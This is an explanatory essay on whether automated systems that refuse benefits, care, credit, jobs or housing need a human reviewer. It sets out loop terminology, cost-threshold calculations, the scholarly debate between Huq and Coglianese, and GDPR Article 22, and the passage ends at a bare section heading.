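# Human review and automatic refusal in AI systems that decide access to benefits, care, services and places

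## What does it mean for an AI system to decide who gets access?

Public offices, insurers, lenders, employers and landlords decide who gets what they apply for, and many now use software for part of that work. Sometimes the software produces a recommendation and a person decides. Sometimes its output is the decision, and an applicant can be refused before anyone has looked at the case. Many arrangements fall between these two, where a person is involved but it is hard to see from outside how much they influence the decision.

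An access right is a person's legal claim to obtain or enter something, or at least to receive fair consideration for it. For example, nobody has a right to a bank loan, but in many countries lenders may not reject applicants because of their race. A refusal is any decision that denies, cuts, suspends or ends access, such as halving someone's home-care hours or freezing a bank account after a fraud alert. The bank account example comes from *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making under British data protection law from the country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision and has the power to depart from what the system recommends. An automatic refusal is one that takes effect without any person having judged the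 case.

| Field | Access right | Refusal | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Income support for people below a legal income limit | The office stops the monthly payment | Software that shows a caseworker whether the claim meets the legal conditions |
| Care | Help at home for a disabled person | The authority cuts 20 hours a week to 10 | A form that turns ratings of daily abilities into a suggested number of hours |
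| Credit | Fair consideration for a loan | The bank declines | A credit score on a loan officer's screen |
| Work | Fair consideration for a job | The employer rejects the candidate | A ranking of candidates for a recruiter |
| Records | Sight of one's own medical file | The hospital withholds it | A search tool that marks passages an officer may need to black out |
| Entry to a place | Entry to a country on a valid visa | The border guard turns the traveller back | A face comparison that the guard can check against the traveller |

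Such tools can look ordinary. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) describes how the German care allowance depends on a form that rates a person's independence in activities such as moving about and washing on a four-point scale. The rating may not fit someone whose needs vary a lot. This can lead to refusing the allowance to someone entitled to it or granting it to someone who is not.

### One application, from form to appeal

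A benefit claim typically passes through intake, an identity check, data matching, a score, a recommendation, a decision, a notice and perhaps an appeal. Software can act at every step. A useful example is Avola, a rule engine that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to work out who qualifies for welfare. People have written the conditions of the welfare law into it one by one. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola through the city's public register of algorithms. This section follows an invented claim, made there by a woman who has just lost her job, and uses other systems at a few steps where they are better examples.

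An applicant begins with an online form. If it demands a document she cannot upload, she never submits the form, so there is no refusal to appeal. An identity check can stop her in much the same way if her photograph or the spelling of her name does not match what is on file.

Next the software compares her claim with the population register and with Suwinet, the network Dutch agencies use to exchange data on work and income. A member of the ombudsman's staff who took part in the study said these records might be out of date. For example, Suwinet might still show her old salary.

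Many offices would now compute a score, such as an estimate of the risk of fraud or of the chance of finding work. Poland's employment services did so between 2014 and 2019, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. An algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories by data such as age, education and work history, and the services gave each category a different level of support. A rule engine doesn't need a score. In the Dutch city, it goes straight to a recommendation that the woman is not eligible because her income is too high, and both the rule and the arithmetic are correct.

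A caseworker decides only at this stage. He has discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes based on the individual case, and may override Avola by replacing its result with another. But a legal adviser from a civil society group pointed out to de Troya and colleagues that the register cannot show the conditions under which caseworkers use this power. They may be short of time or reluctant to write the justification for a deviation, which quality-assurance staff then check. The override rate, the share of the system's results that reviewers change before they take effect, would be one clue, but a low rate could result from either an excellent system or tired reviewers.

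The woman then receives a notice. In SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, this notice is often the only visible justification for how an office applied the rules, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). If hers gives "income too high" as the reason but no figure, she is unlikely to guess that the decision was based on an old salary. If she complains anyway, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for her case. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are changed, excludes everyone who gave up at this point. The city's own human rights assessment of Avola did not track errors and described them as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

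The outdated salary figure determined the outcome of the woman's case at the data-matching step, well before anyone made a decision in the register's sense. De Troya and colleagues present this kind of failure as a hypothetical. They worked with eight people, none of them a caseworker or an applicant, and found no evidence of rights violations in the city's documents. Their study identifies ways the process could fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

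In March 2026 the ICO published findings from its contact with more than 30 employers. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them regarded their recruitment software as decision support because a manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates, but the evidence indicated that the software was often making the decisions alone. In one case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but she reads the green files first, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The tool therefore supports her decisions about green candidates but effectively makes the decision about red ones, even though she clicks the button. Because the employers took part voluntarily, the share that misdescribed their own process is weak evidence about employers in general, but the findings do show how easily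 an organisation can be wrong about whether its system supports decisions or makes them.

*Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal analysis of multi-stage processes, describes both problems in general terms and shows that looking only at the final step misses them. Automation early in a process can rule out some outcomes, whatever people contribute later. A process with enough human input overall can also still be automatic for some of the people in it.

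### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person who takes part in such a process is usually described as "in the loop" or "on the loop", a metaphor that comes from engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) finds what may be one of the earliest drawings of the loop in work by Sheridan and colleagues on remotely operated machines. Sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and the drawing adds a human operator who can monitor or reprogram this circuit. Researchers on aviation and military systems used variations on the idea, and the campaign against autonomous weapons helped to make a three-part version familiar. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon with a human in the loop attacks only on a human command, one with a human on the loop attacks under the supervision of an operator who can override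 it, and one with the human out of the loop needs no human input.

The terms overlapped from the start. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a supervisor on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, noted that the US military's directive used different terminology, in which "autonomous weapon system" included supervised weapons.

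Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to fix the definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" by basing them on the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, which Baum and Laux call a gate. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but they can stop or change it, which is a switch. An older scale of automation puts these at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that the two differ in kind. In a benefits office, a gate would hold a refusal letter until someone signs it, whereas a switch would let the letter go out on Friday unless someone stops it.

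A person whose signature is compulsory is in the loop even if signing has become routine, so being in the loop guarantees very little. Baum and Laux say explicitly that the right causal position is not enough without the information, capacity and authority to use it. Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the phrase "human in the loop". In their view, it now implies safety without telling anyone what the human does, a practice they call humanwashing, after greenwashing. They point out that a robot's control circuit returns to where it started, whereas a decision about a person takes in data from many places and sends no routine answer back to them. The everyday sense of the phrase adds to the problem, since a colleague who is "kept in the loop" gets information and normally does nothing with it. Where legal duties apply only to decisions without human involvement, there is also a motive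 to describe a human role, because doing so can take a system outside those duties.

Wilson and colleagues do not measure how common humanwashing is. Their argument is about language, and they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what the people "in the loop" actually do. The example of the ICO's employers gives them some support, although those employers may have been honestly mistaken. It seems possible to accept most of the complaint and still keep the causal definitions, provided that nobody treats "in the loop" as a complete description of what a person does.

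### Three questions that place a real system

A fuller description needs answers to three questions.

*Can a person change the result before it takes effect?* If an office holds a week's refusals and someone reviews them before the letters go out, the answer is yes, however long the delay. If an auditor reads them a month after the letters go out, the answer is no, though the audit may improve next year's decisions. Designing the software doesn't count as changing the result, because the designers did their work before this person applied.

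Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the facts, time, competence and authority to reach a different result, though the legal tests differ in detail. The Polish advisers could formally override the category that the algorithm gave a jobseeker, but the EDPS reports excessive workloads, too little training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS adds that the reviewer must also want to protect the people concerned, not just the employer's targets.

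If nobody acts, the applicant may get the benefit, lose it or wait, and this default determines who suffers when the office is short of staff.

The first of four invented examples is an online lender. A model scores each application, and the website shows a rejection within seconds if the score is below a cut-off. A complaints desk will look again on request. Nobody can change the result before it takes effect, so the reviewer's facts and authority are irrelevant, and the rejection stands if nobody acts. This is an automatic refusal with the human out of the loop. The complaints desk is a valuable remedy, but it helps only applicants who complain.

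A system is harder to classify if it shows a caseworker a risk score beside each housing claim but lets her change the result and requires her to sign every decision. If she has twelve files a day and the underlying documents, she is judging the cases herself, but if she has eighty files and only the scores, she will probably end up following the scores, and the system becomes close to an automatic refusal. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. The EDPS recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and build its oversight accordingly.

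An assessor might visit a disabled man at home, talk to him for two hours and type her answers into a program that calculates his weekly hours of care. Her employer requires her to accept the figure. On a literal reading of the causal definition, she is in the loop because the process cannot run without her, but she cannot change the result. Once she has entered her answers, the reduction in his hours takes effect automatically. Although she has judged how well he can wash and dress, nobody has judged whether the hours are right for him, which is enough to make the reduction an automatic refusal. The ICO similarly says that a person who only enters the data does not turn the machine's decision into a human one.

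The last system handles free school meals. It approves a family when the records show that the family meets every condition, and it must refer all other cases to an officer. For approvals the human is out of the loop, so wrong approvals will go unnoticed. For refusals the officer is a gate, and as with the caseworker, whether she is a good one depends on the facts, time and authority she has. *AllotNet* (2026), a design study for a model that ranks people for humanitarian aid, proposes a similar limit, under which the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. If nobody acts on a referral, however, the family waits and the child goes without lunch, just as after a formal refusal. When supplies are short, people at the bottom of a ranked queue may also get nothing, even though nobody rejected them.

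### Fixed rules and learned models

None of the three questions is about whether the software is "AI", and it may make no difference to the applicant. A fixed rule such as "refuse if savings exceed 10,000 euros" can refuse automatically, and so can a model that has learned from past cases which applicants tend to default. But the two go wrong in different ways and require different things from a reviewer.

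People write the rules, and other people can read them, as legal experts do when they check Avola's rules against the law. The same facts always produce the same answer, so a mistake in a rule's wording affects everyone in the same position. The data can also be wrong, as with the woman's old salary. A reviewer therefore has two fairly definite jobs, which are to check the facts and to ask whether the rule fits the case. She may skip both because the program seems merely to "implement the law", a risk that de Troya and colleagues raise about Avola.

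A learned model gives an estimate, and somebody has to choose the cut-off. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an estimated 25 per cent chance of default, and the estimate is exactly right. Of every 1,000 people it refuses at that level, 750 would have repaid. The system has worked as designed, and correcting these applicants' records would not have changed the decisions. The refusals are also harder to explain, since they may depend on many small weights rather than one condition that the applicant failed. A reviewer has to ask whether the applicant differs from similar people in the data, which requires information that the model did not have.

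For the ICO, this difference has legal consequences. When a business sets a simple rule about which payment cards it accepts and a machine applies it, the human made the decision. When a lettings platform analyses a person's rental history, landlord ratings and behaviour, and then blocks the lease, the system's evaluation is itself a decision about that person. The distinction is less clear when a system uses a long set of rules to weigh up someone's circumstances or applies a simple rule to a model's score, as many benefit systems do. Here, a refusal counts as automatic if nobody looks at the case before the payment stops, even if a legislature wrote the rule with great care.

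## Why should a refusal need a person, and what speaks against it?

Calling a refusal automatic does not show that anything is wrong with it. The school-meals office in the earlier example could have saved some staff time by letting its software refuse families as well as approve them. People object to automatic refusal for several reasons, which can be sorted by what would answer them. One objection is that machines make mistakes that hurt people, and a machine that made fewer mistakes would answer it. Other objections would still apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than any caseworker. The critics have good evidence about error rates, so it matters how much of the case for requiring a person depends on those rates.

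### What a person is supposed to add

The most familiar worry is that wrong refusals hurt people who are already badly off. An office that pays the wrong person loses money and may recover some of it, but someone it wrongly refuses can lose a flat or miss months of treatment, and a back payment a year later doesn't repair that. Benefits and care are also meant for people who are poor, ill or out of work. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that disadvantaged people are least able to withstand misdirection by an AI system, because they have less room to experiment, fewer guides they trust, less familiarity with institutions and harsher consequences to face. Ji's argument is philosophical, without measurements, and mainly concerns AI that steers life choices, but these reasons seem to apply at least as well to a stopped benefit. The same disadvantages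 also make people less likely to appeal, so an office may never hear about its most harmful mistakes. People with money can more easily avoid automated decisions. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the human treatment that elites get where automation is the general rule, for example from lawyers or from the moderators of online platforms.

The arguments so far depend on results. If caseworkers wrongly refused 50 of every 1,000 entitled people and a machine wrongly refused 10, the people least able to absorb a mistake would gain most from the machine. The alternatives to machines can also be very inaccurate. *AllotNet* collects figures on aid for poor households. In Togo, a model that used phone data to find the poorest 29 per cent of rural households missed 53 per cent of them. The government's options for choosing by area would have missed 55 to 67 per cent. A formula using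 survey data would have missed about 37 per cent, but it needed a register of households that Togo did not have. Each of 42 poverty schemes in 25 countries missed at least 44 per cent of the people it was meant for. So the fact that a machine misses half of the households it should find is not, by itself, a reason to use people instead.

A second reason concerns how an office treats the person it refuses, whatever the result. On this view, the office owes her its reasons and a hearing, and a hearing is only worth having if the listener could change their mind. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020), the most thorough attack on the idea, carefully describes this view before rejecting it. It cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who holds that giving reasons shows respect and opens a conversation, and Jerry Mashaw, who thinks that people need to explain themselves and lose some self-worth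 if nobody lets them. Better accuracy would not satisfy the claim to a hearing, because someone the office refuses correctly has the same claim as someone it refuses wrongly.

Software that writes fluent reasons makes this question harder. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for a tool that reads the transcript and evidence from an unemployment benefit hearing and recommends a ruling. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each recommendation and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they have to revise it, and the state agency investigates the discrepancy. The tool's reasons may well be better written than a tired referee's. But a referee with five minutes can hardly have weighed a whole hearing. The applicant would get a document that looks like the product of a hearing, though perhaps nobody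 was open to being persuaded by what she said.

A person may also be needed for cases that a rule's writers did not foresee. Suppose a benefit stops when a recipient misses two appointments, and a man misses two because he is in intensive care. The records are right and the software applies the rule correctly, but the outcome would embarrass the people who wrote the rule. A caseworker with discretion could excuse him. Whether this is an argument about results depends on what counts as an error. Measured against the rule, the refusal is correct, so it will not appear in error statistics, and software with a perfect score would refuse him too. More training data may not help either, because unusual cases are rare. But the strength of this reason depends on how much discretion the caseworker has. If the law allows no excuse, the caseworker has to stop the money as well.

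Somebody should also answer for the harm. When a caseworker makes a bad decision, the applicant can ask her about it and a manager can correct her. With an automatic refusal, a contractor may have built the model, a policy team chosen the cut-off and another agency supplied the faulty record, and each can blame the others. Even a very accurate system would have this problem, because somebody would still have to answer for its few mistakes. It is less clear that a person must therefore be involved in every case. The law could hold the head of the agency responsible for the whole system, much as it holds a manufacturer responsible for a product that nobody inspected individually. Having a caseworker sign eighty files a day might even make matters worse, because she would be blamed for results she had no time to prevent.

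The last reason for requiring a person is that automatic refusal can shift the burden of proof onto the person refused. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check that gathered data from the web had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into it. Until then, Taylor in effect had to disprove a file that she had not written. Huq adds that public agencies may have a financial interest in leaving bad records uncorrected. Applicants usually have to prove some things anyway, so the shift is clearest when a machine stops a payment that someone already receives. A caseworker would have needed a ground for stopping it, but now a match in a database is enough. Reducing false matches would put fewer people in this position, but it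 would not reduce how much each of them has to disprove.

### What the mistakes cost

Some numbers make the claims about results easier to test. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is ineligible. Suppose that a wrong refusal costs 100, a wrong approval costs 20, and a referral, which sends the case to a person, costs 2. The units combine money and harm, and the figures are invented. Assume for the moment that the person who gets a referral always decides correctly. The expected costs are then:

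- refuse: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- approve: 20 × *p*
- refer: 2

Refusing has a lower expected loss than referring only if 100 × (1 − *p*) is less than 2, so *p* must exceed 0.98. Approving has a lower expected loss than referring only if 20 × *p* is less than 2, so *p* must be below 0.10. The system should refer everyone in between. If the office had nobody to refer cases to, it should refuse anyone with *p* above 0.83, the point where refusing and approving have equal expected losses. Being able to refer cases to a competent reviewer, at a loss of 2 per referral, therefore raises the threshold for automatic refusal from 0.83 to 0.98.

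Small errors in scores this high can do a lot of harm. Suppose the office counts a wrong refusal as a loss of 100 and a referral as a loss of 2. If the model gives an applicant a score of 0.99, the office calculates an expected loss of 1 from refusing, half that of a referral, and refuses. But if the model is overconfident and only 90 per cent of the people who get this score are ineligible, the expected loss from refusing is 100 × 0.10 = 10, five times that of a referral. Out of 1,000 such refusals, the office expects 10 to be wrong, but 100 are. An error of the same size in the middle of the range would do no harm, because the office refers an applicant with a score of 0.60 whether the true figure is 0.60 or 0.51.

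An office can discover this only by investigating people it has refused. A check of 100 refusals would find about ten entitled people instead of one, a difference that is easy to notice. Confirming that a system meets the 0.98 threshold is much harder. If 2 per cent of its refusals were wrong, a check of 100 would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at most one mistake. Offices also have more reason to investigate the people they pay than the people they refuse.

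Reviewers make mistakes too, of course. Say that they wrongly refuse one in ten of the entitled people they see and wrongly approve one in ten of the others. A referral then costs 2 + 10 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*. Here are the two thresholds under this assumption and some others:

| Assumption | Approve if *p* is below | Refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers, costs as above | 0.10 | 0.98 |
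| Reviewers err in one case in ten, in both directions | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Waiting for a reviewer costs each entitled applicant 30 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Each referral costs 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A wrong approval costs 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| A wrong approval costs 100 and reviewers err in one case in ten | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If reviewers can make mistakes, the office should approve many more people without a review, because a reviewer might refuse someone who is entitled. It should automatically refuse only slightly more people. For the applicant whose score of 0.99 really means 0.90, the expected loss from a referral rises to 4.8, which is still less than half the expected loss from refusing her.

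The calculation supports using a reviewer who catches a fair share of the machine's mistakes. If the reviewer always follows the machine, an entitled applicant with a high score still loses her benefit, and the office has paid 2 for a review that changed nothing. Automatic refusal would then be cheaper at every value of *p*. The experiments discussed later address how close real reviewers come to this.

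The ratio of 100 to 20 is also a value judgement, and someone who cares more about public spending could choose other numbers. Huq points out that in welfare a wrong approval may use up money that could have gone to a person in need. Where the budget is fixed, as with emergency aid, this could make a wrong approval as harmful as a wrong refusal. With perfect reviewers, equal harm would shrink the range for automatic approval and leave the bar for automatic refusal at 0.98. If reviewers also err in one case in ten, the bar falls to 0.88. The argument therefore depends heavily on a wrong refusal being worse than a wrong approval, and that difference is smallest where money given to one person comes directly out of another's share.

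### The case for letting machines refuse

Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human officials get tired, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and have racial and gender biases. Decisions on disability benefits in the US differ markedly from one official to another. A single algorithm used across the country would treat like cases alike, and fixing an error in one program might be easier than retraining a large staff. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), they describe human minds and bureaucracies as algorithms too, and rather opaque ones. In their view, the machine only has to do better than the people who now do the job.

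Defenders of human review sometimes give this argument too little weight. An official who responds to an applicant's story can also be swayed by her accent. If two people with the same disability get different answers because different officials handled their files, at least one of them has suffered an injustice, even if the interviews were friendly. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument" and find it far too optimistic about decisions concerning people, which they think involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection seems right for judging whether a parent is neglecting a child, but much less obviously right for checking an income limit.

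But consistency can hide a badly drafted rule. If a thousand caseworkers apply the rule, some will probably notice that it produces absurd results, whereas nobody may notice when software applies it. An office could also avoid automatic refusal and still limit the harm from inconsistent officials by giving them a say only over proposed refusals, like the school-meals office. Officials would still differ in how generous they were, but no official's prejudice could take a benefit away from someone the software would have approved.

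The best-known evidence against human judgement comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on data about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released then missed a court date. In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut missed court dates by about 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42 per cent with no more missed court dates.

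They also trained a second model to imitate the judges, using only the recorded facts. Its decisions were much better than the judges' own, even though real judges see the defendant and hear things that nobody writes down. Whatever the judges were responding to beyond the file mostly misled them. This is a real problem for the claim that a person will recognise the case that the rule-makers did not foresee, because often the person may only think that the case is special. A later paper by Ashesh Rambachan also finds errors in judges' predictions, but gives a more limited picture of how many judges go wrong. He estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions* reports.

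The bail findings may carry over only partly to benefits, care or housing. Kleinberg and colleagues say in a note that they are not proposing to let algorithms make the decisions, and that in practice judges would use the predictions as an aid. Their gains come from a simulation, which had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. An office that refuses people has a similar gap in its data, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The larger difference is that a bail decision depends on whether the defendant will come back to court, which nobody can look up, so the judge can only second-guess the model. Whether a woman earned too much last month is an existing fact, and a caseworker can settle it with a payslip. A reviewer who can obtain new information is in a much better position than one who has only intuition and the data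 the machine used.

Huq goes further than Coglianese and Lai and asks whether any principle supports a right to a human decision, meaning a person's judgement after the machine has classified the case. He doubts that such review would help. Probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq suggests that extra review is "undue process" if it produces more errors overall, even though it might have helped Catherine Taylor.

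These officers and judges could change a result in either direction. A person who reviews only proposed refusals can't add wrong refusals, but she can add wrong approvals. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong approval, as above, she does more good than harm when she corrects more than one wrong refusal for every five wrong approvals she adds, leaving aside the cost of the review. If the two errors are equally bad, she has to correct more wrong refusals than she adds wrong approvals.

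Huq also considers a right to human review of refusals only, and rejects it. He expects that wealth, education and social class will determine who appeals, and that reviewers will be unable to tell honest applicants from dishonest ones. His point about who appeals is convincing, and is a good reason not to make review depend on a complaint. It applies much less where a person must review every refusal before it is sent, because nobody has to ask for the review. Better-off applicants would still tend to have better paperwork, and some dishonest applicants would still be approved.

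Huq also argues that case-by-case correction keeps a poor system going. In his view, if the model lacks an important piece of information, the agency should add it for everybody, and money spent on reviewing single cases cannot be used to test the whole system. He has a point, because a caseworker who quietly fixes the same fault 50 times may keep it hidden from the people who could remove it. But the agency has to learn of the fault somehow, and Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose it. A later fix to the model also doesn't help a woman who needs money for rent this month. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest such decisions in addition to governance of the whole system. This seems the more natural conclusion.

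Huq replies to people in Catherine Taylor's position that a mistake is not in itself a wrong. Criminal courts convict some innocent people, and we accept this because no standard of proof could prevent it entirely. He thinks the question is whether the system as a whole was flawed. But defendants get a trial before they are convicted, so our acceptance of the errors that remain does little to justify leaving out the hearing.

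Huq's reply on dignity is stronger. An interview with a rushed official who ranks you in a few minutes may be humiliating, and welfare claimants in particular might prefer a machine that can't look down on them. Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, where he mentions that eBay's automated system for settling disputes leaves customers more inclined to come back than those who never had a dispute. Huq suspects that wanting a human to decide may come to look like an aesthetic preference that our children will not share. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives evidence that such preferences can be mistaken, since it discusses how people choose human forecasters and decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better.

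This does refute the idea that a human decision is always more respectful. But applicants who prefer a machine can apply through one, be approved by one and decline to speak to the official who reviews a refusal. The claim was that someone should be there to listen if they want to speak. The eBay customers also chose the site and were arguing about purchases, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about people who have nowhere else to get help with rent.

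Huq observes that the state often gives no reasons for its decisions. Police stop people in the street and the Supreme Court declines to hear cases without explaining why. He argues that a machine's decision does have reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its data and aims. But those are reasons for the rule, and the man in intensive care doesn't dispute that there should be a rule about appointments. He wants to know why it applies to him, which nobody has considered. Evidence probably won't settle the underlying disagreement. Huq mentions the view that the state's moral authority depends on letting people take part personally in decisions about them. He admits that he can't fully answer this view, but he doesn't find it compelling. Someone who does will want a hearing even from a less accurate decision-maker, at least up to a point.

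Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed, both as a guarantee of accuracy and as a protection of dignity. He would still involve people before, after and above the loop, with legal means to shape and contest automated decisions. Huq, by contrast, ends by suggesting a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

### Whether delay is a refusal too

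Coglianese mentions people who wait years for a decision under systems run by humans. Every case sent to a person joins a queue, and for somebody who can't pay the rent, a benefit that arrives after the eviction is not much better than a refusal. This delay may be the most practical objection to human review, since staff are expensive and in short supply.

But the delay hurts entitled applicants, and an automatic refusal hurts them more. This is why, in the row of the table where the harm of waiting is 30 for each of them, the office should approve everyone with *p* below 0.64 instead of 0.10, while the threshold for refusing hardly moves, from 0.98 to 0.97. Long queues are mainly a reason to approve more people without a review. Approving the easy cases automatically would also free staff to review the rest.

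The objection is stronger if each referral delays everyone else. Suppose this raises the cost of a referral from 2 to 10. The threshold for refusing then drops to 0.90, and the office could defend many more automatic refusals. A quick refusal can also help the applicant. An ineligible person can look for help elsewhere sooner, and an entitled one can appeal sooner, if she understands the letter and has the strength to appeal.

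### Which refusals this leaves open

The two sides are closer on much of this question than their titles suggest. Huq would not use machines for decisions with an ethical component, or where there is too little historical data or nothing well defined to predict. Coglianese and Lai set four preconditions: enough money and expertise, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, plenty of data, and data that fit the people affected. They give "fairness" and "reasonableness" as examples of goals that are too vague until somebody defines them. A law that depends on whether a parent acted reasonably, or whether a disabled man's needs are exceptional, therefore fails the advocates' own test unless someone first turns it into a formula. Because that formula will not fit everyone, an automatic refusal under such a law is hard to defend from either side.

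The same goes for a refusal where the law gives officials discretion, because automating it means that nobody exercises a power that the legislature wanted somebody to exercise. It also goes for a refusal that depends on a disputed record, or on one that the applicant has had no chance to see, because she is left to prove the record wrong. Catherine Taylor's case and that of the woman with the outdated salary are both of this kind. The case for a person is stronger still when the refusal ends support that someone is living on, because a mistake then does the most harm.

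Predictions by learned models are less clear-cut, and a lot depends on the stakes. If the harm from a wrong refusal were 4 instead of 100, refusing would be better than referring the case at any *p* above 0.50. Some private refusals may be like this, such as when a shop declines credit on a sofa and the customer can pay another way or go elsewhere. The claim to a hearing is also weaker against a shop than against the only office that can pay someone's rent. For housing or medical care, the threshold is again near 0.98, and few institutions could show that their scores are reliable at that level.

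The remaining case is a plain rule applied to undisputed facts. Suppose a man of 40 applies for a pension that starts at 67. He entered his date of birth himself, the law makes no exceptions, and the software refuses him at once. A caseworker would have to do the same, because there is no judgement to make, no discretion to use and nothing for the man to disprove. If the rule is unjust, he would need to persuade the legislature. Huq says that new reasons make no difference under a closed rule, where the law fixes in advance which facts count, and he seems to be right about cases like this. He also says that hundreds of routine decisions turn even broad standards into sets of smaller rules, so review would rarely add anything there either. This is less convincing, because the smaller rules come from past cases and don't cover unforeseen ones.

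A fact should count as "undisputed" only if the applicant has seen it, understood that the decision depends on it and had a fair chance to correct it. Silence isn't agreement, since the applicant may not have opened the letter or been able to read it. Age usually passes this test, although some refugees have no reliable record of their date of birth. Residence passes it less often. If parking permits are only for people living in the city, a program can safely refuse an applicant who has given an address in another city. But if the rule depends on where someone "habitually" lives, a person needs to decide the case of an applicant who sleeps at his sister's during the week and sees his children at the weekend.

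## What do European and British laws say about refusals made by machines?

The main EU rule on refusals made by machines is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public offices since 2018. It forbids most decisions that a machine makes alone about a person, with three exceptions, and gives people some rights when an exception applies. Even a correct refusal, such as denying a pension to a man of 40, requires legal permission if a machine makes it alone. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it with a more permissive rule in 2025. EU governments are now negotiating changes to the EU version.

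### Article 22, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether she will repay a loan. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person it refuses never objects.

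The EU's data protection authorities say in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a decision can still count as "solely" automated under Article 22 when a person is involved. If any human contribution were enough to avoid the rule, an office could hire someone to click "confirm". The authorities expect a reviewer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result.

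A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal position, as when an office refuses housing benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions with "similarly significant" effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment without human intervention. The preamble also refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, which leaves some room to argue that Article 22 does not cover a program that only compares a date of birth with an age limit.

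Paragraph 1 does not distinguish between refusals and approvals. Awarding free school meals changes a family's legal position as much as refusing them does, so the school-meals system that approves families automatically would need an exception too. Germany has made an exception for insurers, which lets their software decide a claim without human involvement if the customer gets what they asked for.

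Under the exceptions in paragraph 2, an organisation may let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. An online lender would usually rely on the contract exception. A benefits office will normally need a law that authorises the decision, because it has no contract with its applicants and consent means little from someone who can't get rent money anywhere else.

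Paragraph 3 requires an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to let the person at least obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automatic decisions must contain its own safeguards, and the Court of Justice of the EU held that these include at least the same three rights. Under paragraph 4, a machine may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This limit is very important in care, where most decisions depend on health data.

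All these rights help a person only after the machine has decided. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 22 gives her a switch that she has to use herself, whereas some American statutes put a gate before the refusal. The online lender in the earlier example could therefore comply with the GDPR if automation is necessary for the loan contract and its complaints desk has the power to reverse a rejection in practice. The prohibition protects people whether or not they complain. Once an exception lifts it, Huq's point about who appeals applies, because the right to a human reviewer mostly helps people who complain.

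### The score that counted as a decision

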